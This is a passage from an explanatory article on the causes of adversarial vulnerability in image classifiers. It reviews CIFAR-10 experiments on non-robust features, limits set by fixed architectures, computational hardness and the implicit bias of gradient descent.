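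However, CIFAR-10 only partly resembles the table problem, where the large features are useless without an enormous training set. On CIFAR-10, the first 512 components alone gave 91% clean accuracy, so most of the class information in the faint directions is also available from stronger ones. Prach and Lampert obtained a closer match by removing components 17 to 512, but those are the components that make real pictures easier to classify than the table problem. Without them, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy and a 1-Lipschitz network reached 35%.

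### Patterns that are useful but fragile

The tiny feature is an example of what Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a useful, non-robust feature. For them, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled y = ±1, it is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

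$$\mathbb E\big[y f(x)\big]>0,\qquad\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can change the input so that the feature indicates the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and does not favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that people can't see. If such non-robust patterns are common, adversarial examples are a natural result of learning them.

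Ilyas and colleagues tested this with deliberately mislabelled pictures. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, picked a new class at random, changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, these look like ordinary pictures with random labels. But a new network trained on them classified 63.3% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

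The changes may also have added faint traces of visible features. In a second version, the new label therefore depended on the old one, so that, for example, every cat might become a "dog". A network that relied on visible features would learn to call cats dogs and do badly on the original test set, but accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

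These results are strong evidence that fragile patterns alone can support a good deal of accuracy. They don't show that all adversarial examples exploit such patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge there may be other causes. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common the other causes are. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. If an altered picture also changes the output of these four, it probably contains a pattern that all the networks have learned. If it changes only the attacked network's output, it probably exploits a quirk of that network's weights, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

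When an ordinary network was attacked at 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks changed the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. But the attacks used the permitted radius to make the new class as convincing as possible, so a quirk of the attacked network might still have been enough to fool it at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, 37% of the successful attacks at 8/255 fell below the same threshold, so these remaining failures seem to have little to do with shared fragile patterns.

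A change to training can reduce one weakness without reducing the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At 3/255, it reduced the share of apparent bugs from 40% to 16%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

If fragile patterns are the problem, removing them from the training pictures should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues approximated this by building new pictures that reproduced only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the resulting network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained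 one. At 8/255, it had only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 again exploited shared patterns, so the network had apparently learned fragile features even from the cleaned pictures. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made of fragile ones, which would make it hard to remove one kind and keep the other. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had argued that many fragile features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features capture.

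The features account mainly explains why ordinary training produces fragile networks. It doesn't by itself explain why the features that remain after adversarial training work much better on training images than on new ones.

### Is the architecture to blame?

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that for some classification problems, every network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks of other sizes exist. They conclude that neither adversarial training nor more data can solve the problem if the architecture is fixed in advance.

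Their construction again has a tiny feature that reveals the label. In one case, each input is a pair of numbers. The first takes the values 2/3, 2/5, 2/7, 2/9 and so on, and the labels alternate between 0 and 1 along this sequence. The second is 0 when the label is 0 and a tiny positive number δ when the label is 1. A network can divide the second number by δ to get the label, but an attacker can then change its answer by moving that number by δ.

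A stable network must use the first number, so it must follow the alternating labels. Along a line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons consists of at most 101 straight pieces, and each piece can cross from one label to the other only once. If the data include 1,000 points from the sequence, the labels change 999 times, so the network must get at least 449 of the points wrong once the attacker has erased the second number. More neurons would solve the problem for these 1,000 points, but a larger sample would contain points even farther along the sequence, and the larger network would fail too.

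The theorem is correct about such data, but Bastounis and colleagues misleadingly describe it as showing that stable networks exist and that deep learning doesn't find them. None of the networks that training searches is stable, so even a perfect training algorithm would fail. The theorem is therefore about what a network of limited size can represent, not about how training chooses among networks.

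The data are also very unlike images whose classes are separated. The labels alternate over ever shorter distances, and the thousandth point is only about 0.0000005 from an input with the other label. No classifier could be accurate on these data and also robust to a change of 8/255 at that point. On CIFAR-10, networks of a fixed size can be robust on nearly all the training images at the usual radius.

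Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, for some training sets, there is a network that fits the data perfectly, but no algorithm can reliably compute even its outputs on the training points. They assume that the algorithm can read the training data to any chosen precision but never exactly. The result therefore matters more for data that can take any real value than for ordinary image files, whose pixel values are stored as whole numbers that a program can read exactly.

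### Too much computation

Training may also fail because finding a suitable network takes too long, even when one exists and the data are sufficient. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn gave an example of such a problem in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). In their example, according to Yang and colleagues, finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes much more computation than finding one that is only accurate. The proof covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data instead of from individual examples.

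A change to the table problem shows how this differs from a shortage of data. Suppose there are 1,000 large features, and the label depends on whether an odd or even number of features in a secret subset are positive, instead of on a random table. One label in ten is then flipped at random. The tiny feature still reveals the label, so ordinary learning is as easy as before. A few thousand examples contain enough information to identify the secret subset, and with it a classifier that is robust on 90% of inputs. But no known method can find the subset in a practical amount of time.

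Hardness results of this kind show that training may be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists and data is plentiful. No comparable result is known for photographs, including those in CIFAR-10.

### The preferences of gradient descent

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and the training algorithm tends to reach particular ones. This tendency, called implicit bias, can favour a fragile classifier even when the loss does not.

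Suppose there are two training examples with opposite labels, and one is the negative of the other. The positive example has one feature equal to 1 and 400 features equal to 0.1. If a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the positive example to the weights. The weights therefore stay in the proportion 1 to 0.1. Dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights gives the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary:

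$$\frac{1^2+400\times0.1^2}{1+400\times0.1}=\frac{5}{41}\approx0.12.$$

A classifier that uses only the large feature has a distance of 1, eight times as large. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate, but gradient descent does not find the more robust one, however long it runs. In this example, the classifier that gradient descent finds is more robust in ℓ2, with an ℓ2 distance of about 2.24, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the large feature.

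In neural networks, the preference can reduce ℓ2 robustness too. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, identified data for which ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks produces fragile networks, although robust ones fit the same data. Frei and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, found the same for clustered data, where the trained networks also classified new, unaltered inputs accurately. Both results are about ordinary training, whereas adversarial training changes the loss. In the linear example, training against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2 would make the 400 small features useless and push their weights back towards zero.

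### Which explanations can hold together?

The data and features explanations complement each other. Fragile features let ordinary training reach high accuracy with few examples, while a robust network has to learn the same labels from other features, which may take many more examples. In the table problem, both explanations are clearly true. Implicit bias is also compatible with them, since it helps explain why ordinary training relies on fragile features when robust ones are available.

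The explanations conflict more when applied to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the networks were too small to be robust, or the optimiser couldn't find robust weights, robust accuracy should be low on the training pictures too, but it was 93% in Yang and colleagues' experiment. This is good evidence that neither is the main cause of the low test accuracy at the current training set size, though it doesn't show that the same networks are large enough to be robust on all new pictures.

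More training pictures should raise robust accuracy if the obstacle is a shortage of data, but should help little on their own if the obstacle is computational. They did raise it in Prach and Lampert's experiments and on RobustBench, so the evidence favours a shortage of data so far, though synthetic pictures also take computation to produce and train on. Prach and Lampert found that the gains from a million generated pictures eventually diminished when the size of their 1-Lipschitz networks stayed fixed, so further progress may need larger networks as well as more data.
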